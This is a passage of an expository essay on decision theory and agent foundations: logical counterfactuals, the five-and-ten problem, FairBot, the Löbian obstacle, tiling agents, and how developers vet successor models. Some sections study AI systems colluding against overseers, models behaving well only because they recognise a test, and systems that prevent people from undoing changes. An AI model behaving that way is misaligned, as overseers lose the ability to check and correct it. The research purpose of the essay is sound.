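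Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would physically bring about. Neither computer can affect the other, so each program treats the other's move as given and finds that defecting is better, earning 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 point each. But two copies of one calculation must give the same answer, so the only possible results are 3 points each and 1 point each. A program that took this into account would cooperate. Defenders of causal decision theory accept that the copies end up with 1 point each, but reply that, given what the other copy did, cooperating would have made things worse.

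If the program defects, the statement "if this program had cooperated, its copy would have cooperated too" is a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a deterministic program gave an output that it does not give. A causal counterfactual is easier to picture. If somebody tampers with the wire that carries one computer's output, the other computer carries on as before. A logical counterfactual changes the result of the calculation itself, and it is hard to say what else has to change with it. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether a program counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time. They thought that a highly capable AI system could have a poor method of answering such questions, and could systematically act badly as a result even if its goals were good.

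### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant use a much simpler choice to show how badly an agent can go wrong. The agent may take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its world, and it decides by searching for proofs about what each action leads to:

```
Agent
1  Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
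   "if the agent takes 5, the world pays x,
    and if the agent takes 10, the world pays y"
   (x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10)
2  If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take 5
3  Otherwise, take 10

World
4  If the agent takes 10, pay 10
5  If the agent takes 5, pay 5
```

Line 1 looks for information about the consequences of both actions. Line 2 takes the 5 only if the agent has proved that 5 pays more, and line 3 takes the 10 otherwise. Lines 4 and 5 set the payout to the amount the agent takes. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the 5, even though it seems that it could never find a proof that 5 pays more and so should take the 10.

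The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to theories such as Peano arithmetic that can express claims about their own proofs. For any sentence P, if the theory proves "if P is provable, then P", then the theory proves P. One might expect a theory to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence, since this only says that the theory's proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent theory can prove it only for sentences that it already proves. (The same limit makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons as it does.)

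Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The search in line 1 will find it, given enough time.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0. Since x is greater than y, line 2 makes the agent take 5.
3. Line 5 then makes the world pay 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take 10. In ordinary logic, an "if ... then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
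5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if P is provable, then P. They use only the source code and elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove this too.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent has proved that if it takes the 10, the world pays 0. This statement is true in the logician's sense, but only because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent goes wrong by treating the statement as information about what taking the 10 would bring. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. Further thinking would not correct the mistake, because the agent's choice of the 5 makes the statement true.

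The program may look rigged, because finding a proof can only make it take the 5. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this and consider a fairer design, in which the agent searches for any proof about what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. It takes the 10 in this simple world, because very short proofs show what each bill pays. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it hardly gets longer when the world is more complicated. If the world's code does the same thing in a way that is harder to analyse, the non-spurious proofs become long and the agent finds a spurious one first.

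### Why probabilities about oneself do not settle the choice

Searching for proofs is a crude way to choose actions, but giving the agent degrees of belief doesn't by itself fix the problem. Such an agent usually evaluates the 10 by averaging the payoffs over the cases in which it takes the 10. The probability of a payoff B, given that the agent takes action A, is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, this is zero divided by zero, so the value of taking the 10 is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code is always certain which action it will take, because the action follows from the code. The value of every other action is therefore undefined.

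A logically uncertain agent can avoid dividing by zero. Before it has worked out what it will do, it might give "I take the 10" a probability of 2%. It must still estimate the payoff in that 2% of cases, and the probability doesn't determine the payoff. Suppose the agent believes that it would take the 10 only if its circuits were faulty, and that with faulty circuits it would probably lose the money. It might then expect 1 dollar on average from taking the 10 and take the 5 instead. Its estimate of 2% may be accurate, since it almost never takes the 10, but for the same reason it gets almost no evidence that its estimate of 1 dollar is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar agent that always takes the left path because it believes that only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could make it go right.

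The standard remedy for lack of evidence in machine learning is to make the agent sometimes act at random and see what happens. The agent must not know when this is about to happen, or it could treat the experiment as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant say that a good way to arrange this is to make the agent behave like the contrary program and do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

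Even so, an agent that experiments at random can draw the wrong conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals once, at random, the interviewer may not foresee it or may excuse it as a fluke, so she may conclude that stealing is profitable. But if she adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see it in her code and not hire her.

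These examples bear on the 2016 dispute over whether a theory of logical uncertainty would help with counterfactuals. Soares thought it would, while an adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project had argued that a theory of counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty but not the reverse. Citing the case of the identical programs, Soares said that to reason "if I cooperate, so does my copy", an agent needs to assign probabilities to "the mathematical function I'm computing outputs cooperate" and to its negation. At least one of these is logically impossible, and standard probability theory doesn't allow a logically impossible statement to have a positive probability. He concluded that a theory of logical uncertainty seems to be a prerequisite for sound counterfactual reasoning.

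Soares's example shows that the agent must be able to reason about something logically impossible. It is less clear that it needs a probability for its own action. A chess program compares moves by examining each in turn, without estimating how likely it is to make them. But the agent does need to judge how likely the other program is to cooperate if the agent itself cooperates. When the other program is similar but not identical, this depends on how the results of two unfinished calculations are related, which a theory of logical uncertainty could plausibly help to determine.

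A theory of logical uncertainty would then be useful for counterfactuals but not sufficient, and later events fit this reading. By 2019 MIRI had logical induction, which lets a computable reasoner assign sensible probabilities to claims about programs, including claims about itself. Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem, and wrote that rejecting logical omniscience does not eliminate the difficulty. The adviser was at least right to doubt that progress on logical uncertainty would also produce a theory of counterfactuals.

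### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Some researchers accept evidential decision theory and try to give an agent suitable beliefs. In this theory, an agent should evaluate an action by what it expects to be true if it takes that action, so it should choose the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including AIXI's inventor, Hutter, built a mathematical theory of embedded agents on this view in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

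Their agent uses a single model to predict both its observations and its own actions. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent and the way it learns. It can therefore learn about other agents from its own behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, it cooperates because its decision to cooperate is evidence that the other copy will too.

Meulemans and colleagues also suggest a way to define what counts as a copy. They measure how similar two agents are by how much shorter a joint description of their programs is than two separate descriptions. An agent that initially considers simpler universes more likely will expect others to resemble it to some extent, because a universe of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe. They prove that such an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

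Their guarantee about behaviour is weaker. If the agents start by giving some probability to the universe they are in, they end up close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. This definition doesn't seem to rule out mistaken beliefs about actions the agent never takes. For example, the agent that takes the 5 because it associates the 10 with faulty circuits also does what is best according to its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to let agents assign some probability to each other's true behaviour, so their fully worked-out ideal agent, like AIXI, has unlimited computing power.

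### Policies without counterfactuals

Sceptics can reply that AI developers don't need to solve any of these puzzles. Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The resulting policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, need not contain any proof or probability about its own output. A network that often chooses between 5 and 10 dollars during training will learn to take the 10, because that earns more reward.

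In 2016, two advisers to the Open Philanthropy Project commented on MIRI's work on self-reference in logic. One expected AI agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic where it is useful, and doubted that such foundational problems would affect them. The other thought the problems probably don't arise for reasoners that use probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use.

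Soares agreed with most of the second adviser's comments. He replied to the first adviser that heuristics approximating a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either, and that paradoxes like that of the contrary program can arise in systems that don't use logic. His reply assumes, without showing it, that trained networks approximate a faulty method. People take the 10 without difficulty, and nobody knows what ideal method, if any, they are approximating. Demski and Garrabrant instead take this as a sign that people do something that works and that no formal theory yet describes. They say their reason for studying the problem is not a worry that intelligent machines will have trouble inferring their own actions.

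The sceptics' answer is less convincing when an agent's reward depends on what others predict it will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob loses least if he is honest. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, p is zero and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will conclude that any card she hides is high, so each high card will cost her a dollar. She then loses an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses only 25 cents.

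A training method that credits each action only with the reward that follows it would teach Alice to show her low cards, since she always loses less by showing one than by hiding it. She would do better to choose her whole policy in advance, knowing that Bob will predict it. Meulemans and colleagues make a broader criticism, arguing that standard reinforcement learning improves behaviour on past data as if the environment were fixed, which fails when other agents are also learning and predicting. Developers might solve the problem with a better training method instead of a theory of counterfactuals, but they would still have to decide which of Alice's choices the method should treat as affecting Bob's predictions.

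### Programs that read each other's code

Software can be far more transparent than Alice. In open-source game theory, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) introduces these games with CliqueBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates only if the other program's code matches its own character for character. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no program can defect against a CliqueBot while the CliqueBot cooperates. But a CliqueBot will defect against a program that differs from it only by an extra space.

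FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Although each FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other will, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which also produces the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem. Let Q be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If Q has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so Q is true. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the two programs' code, so it proves "if Q is provable, then Q". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves Q, and both programs cooperate. No program can exploit FairBot, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about what programs do.

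FairBot may have to search forever, so Andrew Critch studied a version that gives up after examining all proofs up to some length k. Two copies of this program also cooperate if k is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since written out results of this kind in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. Levine lists how large k has to be as an open problem, and the answer determines whether the method could ever be practical. Other researchers avoid proofs by having each program simulate the other. Each program sometimes acts without simulating, so that the simulations don't go on forever.

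These results support MIRI's view that logic can be useful for understanding agents that reason about each other. They also show where a theory of logical uncertainty would help. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof, but Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need to estimate how likely that program is to cooperate before any proof is available. He suggests logical induction as one way to do this.

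AI safety researchers may not want agents to be able to verify each other's willingness to cooperate. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or criticise each other, and two systems with this ability might conspire against their overseers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion. They give each program a probability distribution over what the other program might be, rather than assuming that it can read the other's code in full. A designer controls how much the distribution reveals. In their experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and it led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs spread. They conclude that the designers of safety methods should consider how much AI systems can learn about each other.

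### Language models that read code and predict themselves

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can understand programs of this kind. The researchers collected 239 Python programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies. It was still right 84% of the time when they also replaced every other name in the code with a meaningless string.

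They then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each player could read its opponent's program from the previous round and rewrite its own. The researchers told some players to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it would help. The deceptive players wrote programs with feints but did not score substantially more than their opponents.

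These results partly support the sceptics, because the models predicted what code would do without a formal theory of logical uncertainty. But predicting how a program will treat an unconditional cooperator involves no self-reference. And in the games Kimi K2 played, the opponent read a short Python program, while the model that wrote it stayed outside the game, as Alexei does.

Researchers have studied self-prediction more directly by asking a language model what it would do and then checking whether it was right. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model has to name, for example, the second word of its answer to a question before it answers. The model is set to always pick the word it rates most likely, so in principle its answer is already fixed and its uncertainty about that answer is logical.

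The evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it was using information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers found that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and that a model predicts itself no better than its similarity to itself would explain.

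Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine tests, such as whether they gave in to pressure from a user, and asked the models to predict their own results. The predictions had almost no correlation with the models' behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when the researchers asked them about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Larger, more advanced models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

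The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows all of its own code and searches long enough to prove what it will do. Present language models are far from being able to do this, so this failure is unlikely to affect them soon. The finding about similarity is more relevant to the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, because developers often run many copies of the same model. If models predict similar models best, as that finding suggests, copies may be able to anticipate each other without proofs or access to each other's code.

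Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

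## Trusting a successor one cannot predict

An agent that builds a better version of itself must decide whether to trust a program that will find plans the agent could not have found. This is a harder problem than trust between two copies of one language model, which are equally capable. Soares and Fallenstein thought a great deal might depend on this decision, because they considered it unlikely that people would specify a superintelligent system directly. They thought it more likely that people would build a generally intelligent system, which would then create a superintelligent one or turn itself into one.

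Program verification can already show that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war. The general has far more autonomy and far more chances to invent a strategy nobody anticipated.

### The Vingean principle

An agent cannot check a more capable successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because an agent that could do that would already be as capable as the successor. For example, a club chess player who could work out every move a grandmaster would make could play just as well by making those moves herself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it would be for people to predict machines smarter than themselves.

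The principle rules out only detailed prediction. The club player cannot name the grandmaster's next move, but she can confidently predict that she will lose. An agent might likewise show that its successor will pursue the right goal, even if it cannot predict the successor's actions. MIRI calls this abstract reasoning about a more capable agent "Vingean reflection". In 2015 it published a report on how to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable.

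Soares and Fallenstein wrote that if a system reaches superintelligence by modifying itself, its impact "depends entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about the modifications. They granted that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. But they thought it prudent to check this case separately, because so much depends on it and people make mistakes.

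An agent that rewrites itself many times needs to be very confident in each rewrite. Suppose each one has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, independently of the others. The chance that at least one goes wrong is only 0.1% after a thousand rewrites, but 63% after a million. People often use formal logic when they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. Soares and Fallenstein suggested that an agent might do something similar for dangerous self-modifications, even if it used ordinary uncertain reasoning for everything else. MIRI's researchers studied agents that act only on proofs because proof was the best formal model they had of abstract reasoning. They did not expect real agents to work this way.

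### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether such an agent could approve a successor built on the same design, which could approve another, and so on. They called agents that can do this "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like tiles. They found that an agent with the most straightforward design cannot approve even one such successor.

One model problem in this research concerns an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Suppose the system acts only if it can prove, in some theory T such as Peano arithmetic, that the action will not overwrite the file. It must decide whether to install a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using T.

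If the system could foresee each action of the successor, it could check the proof for each one. The Vingean principle excludes that. All the system knows is that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. It therefore needs a general guarantee:

1. To approve the successor, the system must prove in T that, for every action, if T proves the action safe, then it is safe.
2. Suppose T does prove this. One possible action is to wipe the disk, so T proves "if T proves that wiping the disk is safe, then wiping the disk is safe".
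3. By Löb's theorem, which produced the mistake in the five-and-ten problem, T then proves that wiping the disk is safe.
4. The same argument works for every other action, so the system can prove that anything at all is safe.

If T proves only true statements, it cannot prove that wiping the disk is safe, so it cannot prove the guarantee in step 1. The system then refuses to install the successor. The Löbian obstacle is therefore that an agent of this design either never approves a successor that reasons as it does, or reasons so badly that it would approve any action.

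This problem arises even when the successor is no smarter. The same system running tomorrow will act on proofs that today's system has not seen, so today's system cannot prove that tomorrow's actions will be safe. Paul Christiano wrote in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on the website Arbital, that it is unclear why such an agent should believe that its own continued existence is valuable.

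### Repairs that stay within logic

The known way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 with an extra axiom stating that whatever T0 proves safe is safe, let T2 add the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, because T3 includes the axiom that whatever T2 proves safe is safe. That successor can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0. The agent that uses T0 cannot approve another agent like itself, so the chain ends after three successors, or after a hundred if the first agent uses T100.

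Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this idea in 2015 using HOL, a logic whose proofs a program can check. Their system can reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, to any finite depth the user chooses. For each extra level, it must assume the existence of another inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that one exists. A referee in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) believed this was the first demonstration of such layered reasoning in a general-purpose logic of this kind, and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the system on a program that rewrites itself, and the referee thought it hard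 to predict how the method would perform at scale.

A second reviewer asked why a finite supply of trust was a problem, since a designer could start the agent with far more levels than it would ever use. The reviewer also suggested dividing the agent into modules and letting it improve each one as long as the module kept certain simple properties. MIRI knew of such options and did not find them fully satisfying, which the reviewer considered reasonable. Starting with a very large number of levels looks adequate as engineering. It is an odd account of good reasoning, though, because a person doesn't have to give up an axiom to trust what she will conclude next year, whereas each generation of the agent must accept weaker mathematics than its parent despite having better hardware and algorithms.

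Fallenstein had proposed a partial repair called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. The operating system now has to prove only that the file will survive the next κ steps, rather than that it is safe forever. Under the theory's new axiom, if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

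Suppose the operating system takes one step to install a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will act only on a proof that the file survives κ steps. By the new axiom, the file will then survive κ − 1 steps after the installation. The installation took one step and left the file alone, so the file survives κ steps, which is what the first system had to prove. (If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove.) Löb's theorem does not block this argument, because a proof about κ guarantees only the weaker statement about κ − 1.

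The theory is also safe to believe. When κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially, so everything the theory proves is true. It follows that the axiom holds when κ is 1, and the same reasoning extends to every whole number.

This works well for a goal such as "never overwrite the file", which an agent can break into steps without loss. It is less clear how to apply it to an agent that wants as much of something as possible and has to compare risks. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the technical workarounds as only a partial answer, and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

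### From proof to probability

Probabilities seemed to offer a way out. The obstacle arises when an agent insists on a guarantee that all its successor's conclusions are true, whereas a person would settle for a high probability. She might believe that her arithmetic is right 99% of the time, but she could not derive from that belief that wiping the disk is safe. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. If the obstacle came only from treating every belief as a proof, a good theory of logical uncertainty might remove it.

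But an agent that reasons with probabilities can still contradict itself when it reasons about itself. Let C be the sentence "this agent's probability for C is below one half", and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If its probability for C is 0.3, it knows that C is true and should raise the probability to 1. If its probability is 0.7, it knows that C is false and should lower it to 0. Every other value leads to a similar contradiction. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that an agent can avoid the contradiction if it knows its own probabilities only to within some margin of error, however small the margin. The agent can then give C a probability of exactly one half without being sure whether that probability is below one half.

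The probabilistic logic of 2013 lets a reasoner know almost everything about its own beliefs, but Fallenstein showed in 2014 that such a reasoner can trust itself too much and fall into the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, and it waits whenever it is sure that the button will get pressed later. If it fully trusts tomorrow's reasoning, it can argue that tomorrow it will either press the button or have good grounds for believing that it will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits today. It makes the same argument every day and never presses the button.

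Soares and Fallenstein cited that work in their agenda when they wrote that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics "in a straightforward way". Using probabilities therefore does not make the whole subject disappear. This is weaker evidence about real agents, since the 2013 logic describes an ideal reasoner that no computer can run. Löb's theorem rules out a certain kind of self-trust, but the paradox of the button shows that an agent can also trust itself too much. A theory of logical uncertainty would have to allow an amount in between, and the theorem on self-trust in the 2016 theory of logical induction was an attempt to do that.

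### Judging reliability from evidence

Christiano helped refine the tiling paper at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 and was an author of the probabilistic logic, but his Arbital essay is the best-known case against giving this problem priority. He described the aim as an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and very probably pursues the same goal afterwards. He agreed that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open philosophical questions. But he thought a reasoner as capable as a person would handle self-improvement correctly, as one more decision made under logical uncertainty.

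If that is right, AI researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, whether or not they care about safety. If they don't, they can leave it to a human-level system, which can judge a proposed change to itself about as well as we could. Christiano's objection is therefore to MIRI's reasons for choosing this problem, since a problem that ordinary AI research will solve, or that machines can safely solve for us, fails two of the agenda's criteria.

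The 2016 reviewer who thought that reasoners could judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do, agreed with Christiano. A mathematician who rereads a hundred of her old proofs and finds mistakes in two will expect roughly 98% of her future proofs to be correct. She has learned this from her record, as she might learn how reliable a colleague or a thermometer is. She does not need a theorem that everything she proves is true, so Löb's theorem need not be an obstacle for her.

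The same reviewer thought developers would probably never understand their systems in a principled enough way for such theorems to apply. They would train systems to reason well, and the reliability of those systems would be "ultimately an empirical question". But the reviewer left "room for legitimate disagreement" and rated the work about as promising as other AI safety research. Proof has been a powerful tool, and nobody knew how to apply it to a system that rewrites itself. The second reviewer, who expected AI agents to reason by heuristics, rated the work less promising than typical AI safety research.

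Soares had replied to critics of MIRI's work on self-reference that heuristics approximating a faulty ideal will probably be faulty too. The reviewers understood MIRI to be betting that any good reasoning would resemble logical reasoning closely enough to meet similar obstacles. The button paradox offers some support for this. But the mathematician with her 2% error rate seems to avoid both problems, and Soares does not identify in his reply where her method breaks down.

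Her method has two limits, both unrelated to Löb's theorem. First, it takes a long track record to establish a very low error rate. To be 95% confident that a rewrite goes wrong less than once in a million times, an agent would need to see about three million independent rewrites without a failure. Second, a track record is weaker evidence about a reasoner unlike the one that produced it. A mathematician can infer a lot about next year's proofs from her past ones, because she will be much the same person, but she can infer less about a successor that thinks in ways she has never seen.

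Proof would not entirely remove these limits. A proof that a program protects a file assumes that the disk works and that "overwrite" means what the programmer intended, and our confidence in those assumptions comes from experience. Rewrites also do not all have to be nearly perfect if somebody can notice a bad one and undo it, though MIRI worried about systems that would prevent people from doing so. The objection is therefore strongest when a system improves gradually under supervision, and weakest when it rewrites itself many times in quick succession and nobody can stop it.

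### Tiling without proofs

Armstrong removed Löb's theorem from the problem but did not show that any agent that uses probabilities tiles. Abram Demski has tried to find conditions under which such agents trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove some results of this kind, which they present as preliminary sketches.

Demski and colleagues also define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them never wants its later selves to lose them. The definition of trust applies beyond self-improvement, to people and AI systems. People trust an AI system in this sense if they would not want to change it, and an AI system trusts people if it is content to let them make their own choices, including a choice to shut it down. Demski and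 colleagues think the question of when people can justifiably trust AI may matter even more than whether AI systems can trust their successors.

Some ways of making decisions fail the test. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 45 dollars on average (half of 100 minus half of 10). Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent 10 dollars, so an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses. Such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss into one that pays, which means its way of making decisions doesn't tile.

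Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this. An agent following it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the 10 dollars and has no reason to rewrite itself. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, fixing a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its reward depends only on how it behaves, because whatever it could achieve by rewriting itself, it could also achieve by choosing the same behaviour directly.

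They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that works out all its future actions in one huge calculation has no later self to trust. Such complete foresight is unrealistic according to the Vingean principle. So they turn to a version of the theory in which the agent chooses one action at a time and does not know what it will choose later.

A commuter's choice illustrates the idea of their main theorem. Tomorrow she can take the motorway, which is equally likely to be clear and take 30 minutes or jammed and take 60, or the back road, which always takes 40. If she had to commit to a road tonight, she would choose the back road, because the motorway takes 45 minutes on average. If she waits for the traffic report, she will take the motorway when it is clear and the back road when it is jammed, for an average of 35 minutes. She therefore has no reason to bind her later self, even though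 she can't predict which road it will choose. But if she expected her later self to misread the report and choose the wrong road every time, her expected journey would be 50 minutes, and she would commit to the back road tonight.

The theorem makes this precise for an agent that could force one of its future choices:

1. Forcing a later action is worth the same as learning that the later self would take that action anyway.
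2. That is worth no more than the best action available at that later point.
3. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision procedure, and expects that procedure to achieve at least the value of the best action.
4. So the agent never strictly prefers to force the later choice.

This is the kind of Vingean reflection MIRI wanted, in which the agent knows how its later self decides but not what it will decide. But the assumptions are strong. Each modification may change only one future choice and may not trigger further modifications. The agent's later choices must also be coordinated, because an agent that decides one action at a time can keep making bad choices. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, without remembering the first press, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that it chooses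 red the other time, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1, so it presses red, even though it would do better to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues are most critical of the assumption in step 3. To satisfy it, the agent must estimate the value of its best future action as well as if it already knew which action that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the assumption. If the agent's estimate can be too low by up to some amount ε, no self-modification will look more than ε better than leaving things alone. The error does not grow in the proof. But the agent tiles fully only if learning drives ε to zero for all possible modifications together.

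Demski and colleagues treat how quickly an agent can learn the value of choices it has not yet worked out as a question about logical uncertainty, which they now prefer to call "computational uncertainty". Logical induction supplies much of what they need, but does not fit well with updateless decisions. An updateless agent asks what its early self would have wanted, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to think. There is also no obvious list of things an inductor "observes" when it learns by thinking. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine the two theories did not produce a tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions will lead to one, and describe the results they hope for as more realistic "if still woefully unrealistic".

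The move to probability did much of what MIRI had hoped. Löb's theorem was no longer the barrier, and the question became how well an agent can estimate the quality of decisions it has not made yet. That is closer to the question Christiano thought any capable reasoner would have to answer anyway.

### How people vet successors in 2026

By 2026 developers were using AI systems to help build other AI systems, without waiting for a tiling theorem. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 did not have to predict what Opus 4.8 would do or prove anything about it. People chose the ten faults for Sonnet 5 to correct, and an automated audit scored the resulting model at 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. If the data had made the new model worse on these faults, the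 audit could have shown it, and the researchers could have discarded the model.

The outcome therefore depended partly on people's choice of tests, rather than "entirely" on the first agent's reasoning, as it would for a system that rewrites itself unsupervised. Developers vet the models they release in broadly the same way. The system cards they publish with new models report tests for dangerous capabilities and for misbehaviour such as deception, and other models often help to run or grade these tests. Developers train a system and then judge its reliability from evidence, which is much closer to what the 2016 reviewer predicted than to what MIRI modelled.

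The Löbian obstacle has no role in this process, but the Vingean principle does, because people are now in the agent's position of judging a successor. They can't work out what a new model will do in every situation, so they infer its general tendencies from a sample of its behaviour. This track record is limited evidence, because a few thousand clean tests cannot show that the failure rate is as low as one in a million, and the model may meet situations in use that no test resembled. A model could also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise when a mathematician checks her old proofs.

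Unlike the agents in MIRI's model, today's systems do not usually rewrite the process that produces them. Sonnet 5 supplied data to a training method that people had set up. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's invitation to work on tiling, considered the Löbian obstacle important for a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but preferred to study systems with a "fixed meta level". In such a system the learning algorithm stays the same while the AI it produces can become very powerful. Researchers might find it easier to argue that such a system will end up with the properties they want. The approach avoids the obstacle only while the learning algorithm stays fixed. If developers also let models choose the training methods and the tests, more of the outcome will depend on the models' own judgement, as Soares and Fallenstein expected.

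Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including the ones it would create. The paper mostly applies to AI the familiar arguments for why people should fear such systems. Like the operating system that cannot approve its successor, this AI declines to build one, but it does so because it doesn't know how to align the successor, not because of Löb's theorem. Salib expects many capable systems to reach this conclusion, but allows that some might solve the alignment problem and that others might be able to improve themselves without being able to recognise the risk. Systems that can't recognise the risk would go ahead, so a model's willingness to work on its successor doesn't show that it has judged the successor safe.

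## What logical induction supplied and what it left open

In April 2016 MIRI announced that it could solve two halves of the problem of logical uncertainty separately, but not yet together. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of a reasoner choosing between two programs, quicksort and mergesort, to sort some data. She knows that quicksort is usually faster. She could run both to find out which is faster on this data, but by then the data would already be sorted. She has to choose using what she already knows about the programs, and probability theory doesn't provide a method for doing that.

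### Two halves of a theory

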